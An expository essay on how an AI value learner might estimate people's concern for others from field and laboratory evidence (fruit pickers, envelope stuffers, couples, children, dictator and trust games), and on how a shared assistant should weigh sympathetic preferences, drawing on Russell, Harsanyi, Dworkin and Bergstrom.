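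Friends had a stronger effect in smaller groups, which fits less well. If caring weights are fixed, the effect should depend on the share of friends in the group and hardly at all on the group's size, because a picker in a large group takes less from each co-worker but takes it from more of them.

### Workers who could not see each other

The 2005 article compares the original fruit with another that grows on tall, dense bushes, where pickers cannot see how fast the others are working. Pickers did not hold back on the second fruit under relative pay, even though fast picking lowered their co-workers' pay just as much as it did on the first. Anyone who held back purely out of concern for others should have done so on both fruits, so the article concludes that pure altruism cannot explain what the workers did.

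A selfish picker may also hold back if she expects the others to speed up as soon as she does. In a large field of identical pickers with φ(x) = x and θ = 1, selfish pickers who think only about today each choose an effort of 1, earn 1 and are left with 0.5 after the cost of effort. If they all hold back to 0.59, the effort a caring weight of 0.65 would produce, they each still earn 1 but are left with 0.825.

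A picker who deviates from the group's effort does best with an effort of 1.69, which gives her a payoff of about 1.43 that day. But if the others permanently return to an effort of 1, she loses 0.325 on every later day. Deviating is not worth it if her discount factor γ is at least 0.65. In this example, the threshold for γ always equals the caring weight that would produce the same effort. Selfish people who give enough weight to the future can therefore behave exactly like people who care about each other.

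This arrangement works only if the others notice when someone picks faster. They have to see her do it, because one fast picker barely raises the average in a large field. The table compares the explanations with what the workers did.

| | Relative pay, in view | Relative pay, out of view | Piece rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring pickers | Hold back | Hold back | Work at full speed |
| Selfish pickers who cooperate | Hold back | Work at full speed | Work at full speed |
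| Selfish pickers who don't cooperate | Work at full speed | Work at full speed | Work at full speed |
| The farm's workers | Held back | Worked at full speed | Worked at full speed |

The workers may still have cared about each other to some extent. Someone who is kind only to people who are kind in return also needs to see how others behave, and friends may find it easier to trust each other to go slow. Bandiera and colleagues noted in their 2004 draft that the weight could represent altruism, reciprocity or the strategies just described, but did not then try to tell these apart.

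So 0.65 summarizes how workers behaved in the open fields but doesn't measure their motives. A value learner that treated it as a caring weight would wrongly predict that workers would also hold back among the tall bushes. It might also predict that a worker would privately give up £10 to bring a colleague £16, which the farm study didn't test.

### Concern for an employer

Researchers can separate caring from cooperation by hiring people for a single job, so that workers have no future with the employer to protect. DellaVigna, List and colleagues did this in three field experiments, reported in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (2021). They also varied how much the work was worth to the employer, the test that separated caring from warm glow in the restaurant.

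Suppose a worker earns p for each unit of work and the unit is worth v to the employer before paying her. If her caring weight for the employer is λ, she works until the cost of one more unit, C′(e), equals

p + λ (v − p).

Raising v by a cent then motivates her as much as raising p by λ / (1 − λ) cents. If she only gets a warm glow, worth g per unit, she works until the cost equals p + g, so v makes no difference. To measure λ, the researchers therefore had to vary both the pay and the value of the work.

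In the largest of the in-person experiments, 446 temporary workers stuffed envelopes for six hours, mostly for charities' fundraising campaigns. An envelope normally raised about 30 cents, or 60 cents in rounds when a donor matched the money. In other experiments, people finished a paid job and then chose how much extra work to do. One group of 300 entered research data in an office, and 2,000 online workers checked postal addresses.

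| Task | Effect of paying for the work | Effect of raising its value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Stuffing envelopes | 12% more at 20 cents each than at no piece rate | Under 2% more when the value doubled, not statistically significant |
| Extra data entry | 15.6 minutes at 25 cents a minute, 2.5 unpaid | About 2 minutes more when told that the work was "really valuable", not statistically significant |
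| Extra address checks | 8.4 addresses at 1 cent each, 3.8 unpaid | 0.7 fewer addresses when the value doubled |

The workers did care whether their work was useful, but how useful it was hardly mattered to them. They stuffed 10 percent more envelopes when a charity was going to use them than in training rounds, when the organisers threw the envelopes away.

DellaVigna and colleagues used the envelope experiment to estimate a caring weight of −0.01, with a standard error of 0.04. They estimate the warm glow at 0.46 of an envelope's average value, which motivates workers as much as a piece rate of about 14 cents. An assistant that observed only the useful rounds and the training rounds would have attributed the whole difference between them to caring.

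"Warm glow" here includes the satisfaction of doing something meaningful, the wish to look like a good person, and the belief that one ought to work hard for whoever is paying. The experiments were not designed to separate these. The estimate also relies on the assumption that workers felt nothing for the university centre that paid for the training rounds.

The researchers also gave some workers an unexpected present. In the data-entry job, $15 or a thermos worth $15 led people to stay about four to seven minutes longer without pay. A 40-cent bonus led the online workers to check 1.9 more addresses on average. In the envelope experiment, presents had no detectable effect.

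The envelope stuffers were not necessarily less grateful, because the number of envelopes a person stuffs in 20 minutes responds very little to anything, including money. The estimated elasticity is about 0.1, so a 10 percent increase in the total motivation to work raises output by about 1 percent. Once DellaVigna and colleagues allowed for this, they could not reject the hypothesis that money gifts had changed workers' attitudes by the same amount in all three experiments. A value learner has to make the same correction, because a small change in behaviour can reflect a large change in caring when the behaviour is hard to change. The learner can find out how hard it is to change only by seeing how people respond to something else, such as pay.

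### Couples who bargain

We may learn little about people's concern for a spouse from their concern for a one-day employer. Economists have much more data on families, but couples often decide together, which creates another problem.

Chiappori (1988), in *Rational Household Labor Supply*, proposed modeling a couple as two people with their own preferences who reach a Pareto-efficient decision, meaning that neither could be made better off without making the other worse off. Economists had previously treated a household as if it were a single person. The model makes no assumption about how the couple bargain beyond this efficiency.

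Suppose Ann and Bob have moved in together and have £900 a month to divide between her spending and his. Write U_A and U_B for the satisfaction each gets from their own spending, and w for Ann's bargaining power, from 0 if Bob decides everything to 1 if she does. One way to describe an efficient bargain is that the couple maximise a weighted sum of their effective preferences,

w (U_A + λ_A U_B) + (1 − w)(U_B + λ_B U_A).

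Collecting the terms gives

[w + (1 − w) λ_B] U_A + [(1 − w) + w λ_A] U_B.

The couple's decision depends only on the ratio of the two numbers in square brackets. If satisfaction is the logarithm of spending, so that each extra pound matters less the more a person already has, the couple divide the money in that ratio.

| Explanation | Ann's bargaining power, w | λ_A | λ_B | Ann's share | Bob's share |
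|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal partners who care about each other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | £400 | £500 |
| Ann is in charge but devoted to a selfish Bob | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | £400 | £500 |
| Both are selfish and Bob is slightly stronger | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | £400 | £500 |

This holds beyond the example. *Collective Labour Supply and Welfare* (Chiappori, 1992; first circulated as a working paper in 1989) shows that selfish and caring preferences have exactly the same testable implications for couples who decide efficiently. Suppose a caring couple could make Ann's own life better without making Bob's worse. Both would want to, because Ann gains and Bob is glad for her. They therefore make every such improvement, so whatever they choose is also efficient for two selfish people. A selfish couple with the right balance of power could have made the same choice.

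Caring does rule out some outcomes. At λ_A = 0.5 and λ_B = 0.2, Ann would keep only £600 even if she had all the power, and Bob would leave her £150 if he had all the power. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, describe this as affection removing the most unequal of the efficient outcomes. But a selfish couple can also settle on a fairly equal division, so such a division does not prove affection.

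Chiappori showed that efficient couples behave as if they first divided their nonwage income and then each decided separately how much to work and what to buy. An observer can recover each partner's self-regarding preferences from the couple's working hours, along with the division of nonwage income up to a constant. An assistant could therefore learn what Ann and Bob each want for themselves without learning whether they care about each other.

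The restaurant example was easier in this respect because Ann and Bob took turns deciding. When Ann decides alone, w is 1, and what she gives up for Bob depends only on her tastes, his tastes and her caring weight. When they bargain, the observer also has to know how much power each of them has.

### When it matters what the other person consumes

Chiappori's result applies when each partner cares about the other's satisfaction and lets the other judge what is satisfying. Parents often care differently. They may want a child to eat more fruit and fewer biscuits, whatever the child prefers.

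Bruyneel, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the willingness-to-pay for others’ consumption*, show that this kind of concern has testable implications, even if people decide efficiently. They had pairs of children choose together between bundles of grapes, mandarins and letter-shaped biscuits, and then divide the food. For each pair, they calculated how much the children would have to be willing to pay for each other's consumption to explain their choices. On their scale, 0 means selfishness is enough to explain the choices, and 1 means each child would have to care only about what the other eats.

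Selfish preferences described the children's choices poorly, and by Chiappori's result, so did concern for the other child's overall satisfaction. Assuming that children cared about what the other one ate improved the fit more than assuming that they disliked inequality. Good friends were willing to give up more for each other's consumption than other pairs were, and eleven- and twelve-year-olds were willing to give up less than younger children. An assistant should be careful with these numbers, because a child who wants a friend to have grapes may be thinking of what the friend likes, or of what the child would like in the friend's place.

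### Caring in shared purchases

Efficiency is a strong assumption. Christopher Udry's 1996 study found that farming households in Burkina Faso lost about 6 percent of their output because of how they divided labour and fertiliser between the husband's plots and the wife's (cited in an earlier version of a paper by Cherchye, Cosaert and colleagues). The assumption is also hard to test. Naidoo (2014) showed that couples who don't cooperate can still pass economists' tests for efficiency if they make transfers that the researcher doesn't see.

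Cherchye, Cosaert and colleagues (2017), in *Group consumption with caring individuals*, drop the assumption and suppose that each person decides alone, taking the other's purchases as given. Caring then shows in purchases of things that both people use. Suppose an evening's film costs £6, and is worth £4 to Ann and £3 to Bob. An efficient couple would buy it, because it is worth £7 to them together, but if both are selfish and decide alone, neither will.

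Let θ now stand for how much each of them counts an extra pound for the other relative to an extra pound for themselves. Ann then values the film at 4 + 3θ pounds and buys it if θ is at least two thirds. In general, if the film is worth τ_A to Ann and τ_B to Bob, they keep buying films until

max(τ_A + θ τ_B, τ_B + θ τ_A) = price.

At θ = 0, only the keener partner's own enjoyment counts, while at θ = 1 both people's enjoyment counts in full and the outcome is efficient. The less a pair buy of something they both enjoy, given what it is worth to each, the lower their θ must be. The model doesn't allow for spite, since θ can't be negative. It also measures enjoyment in pounds rather than satisfaction. If Bob is much poorer than Ann, a pound may mean more to him, and θ will then differ from the caring weight λ.

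Applying this requires knowing what the film is worth to each person alone. Cherchye and colleagues tested their model on 122 children in two Belgian schools, paired at random within three age groups. Each child first made nine choices alone between time watching a film, mandarins and biscuits, at varying implicit prices. Then each pair made nine similar choices together, watched the film together and shared the food. For the solo choices, the researchers halved both the price of the film and each child's budget, so that a child could pick the same bundles as a pair. A child choosing alone weighed the film only against their own food, so these choices showed what film time was worth to that child.

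The test is for contradictory choices: a child who picks one bundle when another was affordable should not later pick the other when the first would have been cheaper. The researchers measured how much of the budget they would have to treat as wasted to remove all such contradictions. This amount averaged 6.0 out of 432 units per pair if they assumed θ = 0, 5.9 if they assumed θ = 1, and 5.5 if they let each pair have its own θ. It was about 26 for random choices.

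The children therefore chose fairly consistently, but the flexible model's better fit is weak evidence of caring, because that model contains the other two as special cases and so can never fit worse. The researchers found no significant difference between the selfish model and the efficient one.

The estimates of θ varied widely in precision. For 14 of the 61 pairs, the choices fixed θ almost exactly. For 26, every value from 0 to 1 fitted equally well. On average, the choices narrowed θ only to between 0.21 and 0.82, even with the help of solo choices and the assumptions that both children in a pair have the same θ and that it stays the same throughout.

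Pairs of children who spent a lot of time together at school had an upper limit on θ about 0.2 higher than other pairs, though the sample was small. More assertive pairs may also have had higher limits. Cherchye and colleagues suggest that assertive children may tell each other more openly what they want and work harder to reach an agreement. If so, their higher limits may reflect negotiating skill more than affection.

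### Caring or side payments?

Cherchye and colleagues also prove that their caring model is equivalent to one in which everyone is selfish but people pay each other. In the film example, if θ is two thirds, Ann buys the film because she counts Bob's £3 of enjoyment as £2 of her own. If she is instead selfish but Bob gives her £2 towards every film she buys, the film costs her £4, which is what it is worth to her, and she still buys it.

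For every outcome with caring people, some division of income and set of transfers would lead selfish people to make the same purchases, and the reverse is also true. The transfers need not involve cash. Bob might do the washing-up after a film, or let Ann have the last biscuit. If the assistant has no record of these favours, it can't tell from the purchases whether Ann cares about Bob or he is doing her favours in return.

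The value learner could learn more from an evening when Bob cannot repay Ann. Suppose she can leave a film for him to watch while she is away, he will never find out who paid for it, and it is worth more to him than usual. If her θ is two thirds and the film costs £6, she should buy it if it is worth at least £9 to him. If she were selfish, she would not buy it, just as the pickers stopped sparing their co-workers when nobody could see them.

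## What do experiments with payoffs add?

In the laboratory, economists can create a situation similar to an evening when Bob can't repay Ann, which is hard to arrange at home. In a dictator game, one person divides money between themselves and someone else, who has no say. The experimenter sets both people's payoffs, so nobody has to infer how much money each outcome is worth to them. The recipient can't retaliate or return the favour, and usually neither person knows who the other is. The experimenter also assigns the pairs, so people can't choose their partners based on their mood.

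### Varying the price of giving

A single division of money reveals little about the caring weight λ. If Ann follows the linear form when splitting €10 with a stranger, she gives away everything when λ is above 1 and nothing when it is below 1. Experimenters learn more by offering several choices in which giving costs different amounts. For example, in each choice Ann could take €12 and leave the stranger €2, or choose an alternative that gives the stranger €4 more.

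| Alternative for Ann and the stranger | Cost to Ann per euro given | Ann chooses it if |
|---|---|---|
| €11 and €6 | €0.25 | λ_A > 0.25 |
| €10 and €6 | €0.50 | λ_A > 0.5 |
| €9 and €6 | €0.75 | λ_A > 0.75 |

If she accepts the first two alternatives and refuses the third, her weight is between 0.5 and 0.75. A fourth choice, in which the alternative costs her €2.50, would halve that range. To test for spite, the experimenter can offer her a choice between €12 for herself with €6 for the stranger and €11 for herself with €2 for the stranger. Only someone with a weight below −0.25 would give up €1 to reduce the stranger's payoff by €4.

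Repeating the choices also shows how noisy they are. Under the logit rule, the log-odds of giving are β(4λ_A − cost). If Ann gives 80 percent of the time when it costs €1 and 35 percent of the time when it costs €3, her log-odds fall by 2 as the cost rises by €2. This gives β = 1 and λ_A = 0.6. The stranger's noise parameter doesn't matter, because the stranger never chooses.

All of this treats money as a measure of what each person wants for themselves. If Ann thinks a euro is worth twice as much to the stranger as to her, her caring weight of 0.3 will look like 0.6. She may also give for the warm glow, the pleasure of giving itself.

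### Three types of giver

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2016), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, used this approach with students in Zurich. In each of two sessions three months apart, the students made 39 choices in dictator games and 78 in similar games where the other player had first treated them kindly or unkindly. Of the 200 students in the first session, 174 returned. The researchers excluded 14 who chose very inconsistently and analysed the other 160.

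They assumed that the students belonged to a small number of types, but used the data to determine what each type was like. Three types gave the clearest and most stable classification. The table shows each type's first-session estimates, converted into caring weights.

| Type | Share of students | λ when better off than the other | λ when worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 41% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
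| Moderately altruistic | 47% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | 12% | −0.13, not statistically different from zero | −0.30 |

The article reports that people of the last type would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone better off, but its own formula gives 30 cents.

A single λ therefore describes many people poorly. A strong altruist would give up 50 cents to bring someone a dollar when she is the richer one, but not when she is the poorer. A value learner with data only on her choices with poorer people would overestimate her generosity to richer ones. Strong altruists also give more after being treated kindly. Those who were ahead would then pay up to $1.59 to give the other person a dollar.

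No purely selfish type emerged. By contrast, Iriberri and Rey-Biel (2009), in *Elicited Beliefs and Social Information in Modified Dictator Games*, sorted 60 people into four predefined types and classified 44 percent as selfish. The two results may be compatible, because moderate altruists will pay at most about 15 cents to give someone a dollar and would look selfish in any experiment where giving a dollar always cost 20 cents or more.

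Bruhin and colleagues also tested whether the types predicted behaviour in other games. In ten trust games, students decided whether to repay another player's trust at varying cost. Personality, cognitive ability and background explained 6 percent of the variation in their choices. Adding predictions based on their types raised this to 35 percent, and separate estimates for each student did no better.

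Some predictions based on the students' estimated weights failed. Students averse to being behind were predicted never to repay trust, but they often did when it was fairly cheap. Both altruistic types punished unfair players, which was also contrary to prediction. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that kindness and unfairness were more obvious in these games than in the original ones. They also warn that students may be unrepresentative, and that none of the dictator games let people who wanted an equal split choose one.

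### Preferences, or beliefs about preferences?

In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants did the same task as a value learner. In one experiment, 83 students watched four programmed players choose between pairs of payoffs and predicted the players' later choices. The students never chose payoffs themselves, so the experiment shows how people learn about others' preferences but not what the students' own preferences were.

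In the other experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting each other's choices. The researchers used the data to compare 476 utility functions. The best one had seven parameters: weights on one's own payoff, the other's payoff, being behind and being ahead, plus three exponents that let large amounts count for more or less than in proportion to their size. The estimates from students' choices describe their preferences, while those from their predictions describe what they believed about others before seeing them choose.

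This distinction matters for the study's main numbers, which are inconsistent. The introduction says that people valued their own payoff about three times as much as the other person's and that about 27 percent had negative altruism. In the detailed results for choosers, the ratio is about nine, based on only 30 people after excluding those with negative weights, and 51 percent had negative altruism. In the students' initial beliefs, the average weights were 0.46 on a chooser's own payoff and 0.15 on the other person's, a ratio of about three. The introduction's ratio therefore fits what people expected of others better than what they did themselves.

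Negative altruism also differs from a negative λ, because the model accounts for envy and guilt separately. Here are two descriptions of the same person, with all exponents set to 1.

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own payoff | 1 | 1.3 |
| Altruism | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Envy (dislike of being behind) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Guilt (dislike of being ahead) | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When this person is ahead, an extra euro for the other person is worth 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 to her in the first description and −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5 in the second. Her own extra euro is worth 0.7 in both. The descriptions also agree when she is behind, so no choice could show whether her altruism is positive or negative. Stanley and colleagues can separate altruism from envy and guilt only because the exponents they estimate differ from 1. The share of people they call "sadistic" therefore depends on how accurately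 they estimated those exponents.

Stanley and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. Their participants were unpaid undergraduates, nobody could lose points, and the comparison of 476 functions used a simplified model in which people didn't learn. Players could also meet again, so some apparent spite may have been punishment for an earlier choice. The lack of pay may also matter, since Iriberri and Rey-Biel found that unpaid answers were noisier and more generous than paid ones.

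### When the other player also chooses

In a dictator game, Ann knows what will follow from her choice. If Bob, the other player, also acts, her choice depends on what she expects him to do. *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, by van Leeuwen, Alger and Weibull (2019), includes a trust game with this problem. If Ann doesn't invest, she and Bob get 30 points each. If she does, Bob can share, which gives them 60 each, or keep most of the points, which leaves her with 20 and him with 80.

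Let p be the probability she gives to Bob sharing. In the linear form, she invests if

λ_A > (10 − 40p) / (50 − 20p).

If she is certain that Bob will keep the money, she invests only if her caring weight is above 0.2. If she thinks he will share more than a quarter of the time, she invests even if she is selfish. An observer who sees her invest can't tell whether she cares about Bob or trusts him.

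Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore asked their 136 participants what they expected others to do at each point in 18 games, and paid them for accuracy. The researchers estimated participants' preferences from both their choices and these beliefs.

Strategic games can also separate motives that look the same in a dictator game, such as altruism and what the researchers call Kantian morality, which means giving some weight to what would happen if the other person acted as you do. Suppose two people each decide how much they would give before a coin toss picks the giver, and the experimenter multiplies the gift by m. An altruist gives everything if her caring weight is above 1/m, and a Kantian does the same if her weight on the moral concern is above 1/m, so varying m can't tell them apart. In a trust game, however, a Kantian's decision to invest also depends on whether she would share if she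 were in the other player's place.

The estimates also depend on how people value money. When van Leeuwen and colleagues allowed for each person's aversion to risk, most people seemed to enjoy being ahead. But 80 of the 109 people in their main analysis seemed to dislike being ahead when the researchers assumed that everyone was neutral towards risk.

### Can researchers just ask what people believe?

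Asking about beliefs works only if people's answers don't simply reflect their own preferences. Iriberri and Rey-Biel found that selfish people expected everyone else to be selfish, while people who cared about total welfare had the most accurate beliefs. Stanley and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relation between people's own preferences and their initial beliefs about others. But they estimated both from noisy choices, and the noise could have hidden a relation.

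People can look more considerate than they are when their own generosity is related to what they think others expect. Economists call people guilt-averse if they dislike giving someone less than that person expects. Suppose Ann is selfish and assumes that Bob expects her to be, while Cara is generous and assumes that he expects generosity. Neither is trying to live up to his expectations. A researcher comparing them would still find that Cara, who thinks Bob expects more, gives more, and could mistake this for guilt aversion.

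In *Learning about a Class of Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information on Beliefs* (2011), Bellemare and Sebald describe earlier work with Martin Strobel that measured the size of this error. They found that the correlation between preferences and stated beliefs could double the measured level of guilt aversion.

People's beliefs about others' choices can also change what they do, even when those choices don't affect their own payoffs. Iriberri and Rey-Biel told participants how others had divided the money, then had them play the games again. None of the selfish participants changed type, but almost half of the rest did, and those who changed tended to become more selfish. A value learner that had estimated caring weights from the first round would have been wrong about many of these people by the last round.

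### Reporting a range instead of a number

Researchers can also avoid asking about beliefs and report every value of a preference that fits the choices under some possible belief. In the trust game, if nothing is known about p, Ann's decision to invest rules out only caring weights below −1, and a decision not to invest rules out only weights above 0.2. If other evidence shows that p is between 0.2 and 0.3, investing implies a weight above −0.05, and not investing implies a weight below 0.04. These ranges assume that she makes no mistakes.

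Bellemare and Sebald (2019), in *Measuring Belief-Dependent Preferences without Information about Beliefs*, used this approach in an online experiment with 2,155 members of a Danish panel. Player A decided whether to let player B choose. If A did, B could take 210 points and leave A with 30, or take 150 and leave A with 60, 90 or 120, depending on the game.

| A's payoff if B is generous | Cost to B per point A gains | B chose the selfish option |
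|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 48% |
| 90 | 1 | 41% |
| 120 | 0.67 | 35% |

In the first game, B could disappoint A by 0 to 30 points, depending on what A expected. Almost half of the B players chose the selfish option. If everyone had the same preferences and mistakes were equally likely in either direction, this would mean B was nearly indifferent between the two options. Guilt would then have to offset the 60 points B gave up by being generous, so each point of disappointment would have to bother B at least as much as losing 2 points. The strength of guilt has no upper limit here, because A may have expected very little.

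The researchers measured how often people make mistakes instead of assuming a rate. They used 200 other games in which B's choice didn't affect A, so guilt and reciprocity couldn't matter.

The researchers concluded that their estimates of guilt aversion were implausibly high. This suggests that something else motivated the generosity, as does the fact that only about 3 percent of B players said they wanted to avoid disappointing A. The estimated range for reciprocity was narrow and showed a significant effect. Individual motives also varied widely, so a single number would have described the group poorly even if the researchers had known everyone's beliefs.

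Their earlier study, with nearly 1,500 people in the Netherlands, had found the opposite. People were willing to pay at least €0.08 to avoid letting someone down by €1, but reciprocity had little effect. The studies used different games, so they don't necessarily conflict, but neither gives a measure of guilt or reciprocity that a value learner could safely apply elsewhere.

In the Danish study, estimates based on people's stated beliefs generally fell within the ranges. Bellemare and Sebald take this as a sign that the stated beliefs were not badly biased. This test was easy to pass for guilt because the range had no upper limit.

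### Do laboratory weights apply outside?

Bruhin and colleagues cite several older studies that found correlations between behaviour in the laboratory and outside it, including in trust, charitable giving and contributions to shared resources. These correlations suggest that people who are relatively generous in one setting tend to be relatively generous in the other, but they don't show that the caring weights are the same size in both. If everyone cared four times as much about their friends as about strangers, a dictator game between strangers could perfectly rank people by how much they care about their friends and still give a weight for friends that was only a quarter of the true one.

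The workplace experiments show how much the weight people put on others' gains can differ. On average, the Zurich students would pay about 33 cents to give a poorer stranger a dollar, whereas the temporary workers who stuffed envelopes put roughly zero weight on their employer's gains. The participants, recipients and tasks all differed, so this doesn't prove that laboratory experiments exaggerate generosity. But a value learner that applied the students' weight to the workers would have overestimated how much they cared about their employer's gains.

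A better test would measure the same person's concern for the same recipient in both settings. Ann could play dictator games with Bob as the recipient, and the assistant could then use her caring weight from those games and what each of them orders alone to predict what she picks when they eat together. But if they both knew who was playing, Bob could buy her dinner afterwards, so the game would no longer rule out repayment. To prevent this, the experimenter could tell Ann that the money was for Bob without telling Bob where it came from.

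## How should an AI assistant use separate estimates?

Suppose Ann and Bob share an AI assistant, which has to choose between two plans for Saturday. Plan P gives Ann 6 units of enjoyment and Bob none, while plan Q gives Bob 5 and Ann none. Ann's caring weight is 0.5 and Bob's is zero. Even if the assistant knows all this and has a common unit for their gains, it still has to decide what to add up.

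| | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's own gain | 6 | 0 |
| Bob's own gain | 0 | 5 |
| **Sum of self-regarding gains** | **6** | **5** |
| Ann's gain, counting her concern for Bob | 6 | 2.5 |
| Bob's gain, counting his concern for Ann | 0 | 5 |
| **Sum of effective gains** | **6** | **7.5** |

The self-regarding sum favours P and the effective sum favours Q. The effective sum counts Bob's enjoyment one and a half times, once for him and another half because Ann cares about it, but counts Ann's only once, because Bob doesn't care about hers. Ann would choose P, so by including her concern for Bob, the assistant ends up choosing a plan she doesn't want.

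In a larger group, the effective sum multiplies each person's gain by one plus the total caring weight that everyone else places on it. People with many friends therefore get more weight than loners. If each person cares equally about all the others, the person who cares least gets the most weight.

### Should sympathy count?

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin called preferences about what other people get "external" and objected that including them in the sum of preferences amounts to double counting. His example in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) is a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers' own wishes count extra. Harsanyi at first wanted to exclude only hostile preferences, but later excluded kind ones too, so that people with many well-wishers would not count for more than others. Robert Goodin's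 1986 essay *Laundering Preferences* gave this kind of filtering its name. Unlike rights, which limit what a decision may do to people, laundering limits which preferences go into the sum.

Economists face the same question when they add up the benefits of a public project. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) describes Alice and Bob, who live together and could rent a larger apartment for an extra $250 a month. Alice would pay $100 for her own study and $50 for Bob to have a lounge, and Bob would pay $100 for his lounge and $50 for her study. These amounts add up to $300, so the apartment looks worth taking. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and loses $25. Each also cares about the other's loss half as much as their own, so each is $37.50 worse off in total.

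The $300 counts their pleasure in each other's rooms but not their regret at each other's rent. According to Bergstrom, Milgrom argued in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?* (1993) that analysts should add up only private values, and Michael Hanemann replied that values based on altruism are as legitimate as any others. The choice can change the total a great deal. In a survey Bergstrom cites, residents of Greensboro, North Carolina, said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for the whole state as for themselves alone.

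Plans P and Q don't involve the apartment mistake, because their numbers already allow for any costs. Bergstrom's analysis gives a reason to prefer P if people can compensate each other. If the units were pounds, Ann could accept P and give Bob £5.50, leaving both better off than under Q. But she can't give Bob an evening's enjoyment, and if she doesn't compensate him in some other way, P favours her.

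Bergstrom's argument also assumes that people care about each other's overall satisfaction. He cites work by Michael Jones-Lee on people who care specifically about others' safety. In that case, the right measure lies between the private and full values.

### When leaving out sympathy overrules everyone

Now suppose Bob is Ann's young son and her caring weight is 1.5. Q is worth 7.5 to her and P only 6, so both of them want Q. An assistant that adds up self-regarding gains would pick P, because those gains total 6 for P and 5 for Q. Overruling both of them for the sake of fairness to Ann would be paternalistic.

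This can't happen if everyone's caring weight is between 0 and 1. Ann then accepts a loss for Bob's sake only if he gains more than she loses, so any plan they both prefer also has the larger self-regarding sum. In our first example, the assistant can even reproduce that sum from effective gains. If g_A and g_B are their own gains, counting Ann's effective gain twice and Bob's once gives

2 (g_A + 0.5 g_B) + g_B = 2 (g_A + g_B).

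The two sides therefore disagree about how much weight each person's effective preference should get. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019) cites a theorem of Harsanyi's about such weights. If people share the same beliefs about the future, any policy that can't be improved for one person without harming another maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The theorem doesn't settle the disagreement, because it allows any positive weights and so permits both P and Q. Critch, Russell and Desai extended it to people with different beliefs, whose weights then depend on whose predictions turn out to be correct.

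### Russell on kindness and spite

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) proposes that a robot serving two people should maximise the effective sum. He points out that this tends to leave the kinder person with less.

Suppose the assistant has £900 to divide between Ann and Bob, with the original caring weights of 0.5 and zero. As before, each person's satisfaction is the logarithm of what they spend.

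| Who or what decides | Ann's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|
| The effective sum | £360 | £540 |
| The self-regarding sum | £450 | £450 |
| Ann | £600 | £300 |

Russell considers the objection that this is unfair to the kinder person. He replies that in the simple model the kinder person would be at peace with the outcome, and that someone who resented it would have to be modelled differently. The kinder person would even resist a transfer in their own favour, he writes, because it would lower their overall happiness. His example is a parent with a newborn daughter.

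That doesn't follow from his model. The assistant counts Bob's gains at 1 + λ_A, while Ann counts them at only λ_A, so it gives him more than she would. It leaves her £360, but she would choose £600. Even if Ann were a devoted parent with a caring weight of 2, she would keep £300 for herself, and the assistant would leave her £225. The fairness objection therefore stands, and the self-regarding sum seems a better default for dividing things between adults. The assistant should still check that it isn't choosing something nobody wants.

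Russell treats spite differently from kindness. Suppose Ann is selfish and Bob has a caring weight of −0.5. The effective total for P is then 6 − 3 = 3, against 5 for Q, so Q wins because Bob resents Ann's enjoyment. Russell follows Harsanyi, who argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help them hurt another, and thinks designers may reasonably leave such preferences out, though he calls for caution. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he adds that one person's right to life outweighs another's religious belief that requires killing them, which limits the weight any such belief can have.

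Envy and pride are harder to deal with. In Russell's formula, someone who cares about Bob by C, but also dislikes being behind him by E and enjoys being ahead by P, has the overall utility

(1 + E + P) × own well-being + (C − E − P) × Bob's well-being.

Dividing the second coefficient by the first gives the caring weight an observer would measure. If C = 0.8 and E + P = 0.2, the measured weight is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5, the same as for someone with C = 0.5 and no envy or pride. If C = 0.5 and E + P = 1, the measured weight is −0.25, so a person who cares about Bob looks spiteful.

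An assistant that set every negative weight to zero would treat this last person as selfish. To recover the 0.5, it would have to remove the envy and pride separately, which it can't do from behaviour of this kind. In his slides, Russell recommends removing sadism, pride and envy. In the book, he is more hesitant about pride and envy, partly because they are hard to separate from caring and partly because they may be essential to self-esteem.

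### When people know the assistant is watching

An assistance game is a model in which a machine tries to maximise a person's payoff without knowing what that payoff is. The person may then choose differently to inform the machine. In Russell's example, someone values paperclips at 49 cents each and staples at 51 cents each. They make two items, and a robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Making two staples is worth 2 cents more than making one of each, but the robot would respond with 90 staples, for a total value of $46.92. Making one of each shows the robot that the person values the two about equally, so it makes 50 of each, for a total value of $51.

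When the assistant serves several people, one of them may try to mislead it. Suppose Ann knows that it uses the effective sum. If she stops giving way to Bob and the assistant concludes that her caring weight is zero, it will pick P, which she values at 6, over Q, which she values at 2.5. This gives her a reason to hide how much she cares about Bob. Using the self-regarding sum removes this reason, though she and Bob could still gain by exaggerating their tastes.

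*Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a 2020 paper by Arnaud Fickinger, Russell and others, connects this problem to impossibility theorems about voting. It also examines how far the drawbacks of making misleading choices discourage people from making them. For Ann, the drawback is having to sit through dinners at which she has ignored what Bob wanted.

### An assistant for one person

An assistant that gave everyone's interests equal weight might soon leave its owner. Russell imagines a robot that leaves its hungry owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. He concludes that the robot will need some loyalty to its owner, perhaps related to the price she paid for it.

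When Ann's personal assistant helps her choose a birthday present for Bob or plan a family meal, it should follow her effective preference. If it planned the meal around Ann's own tastes, it would misread her request.

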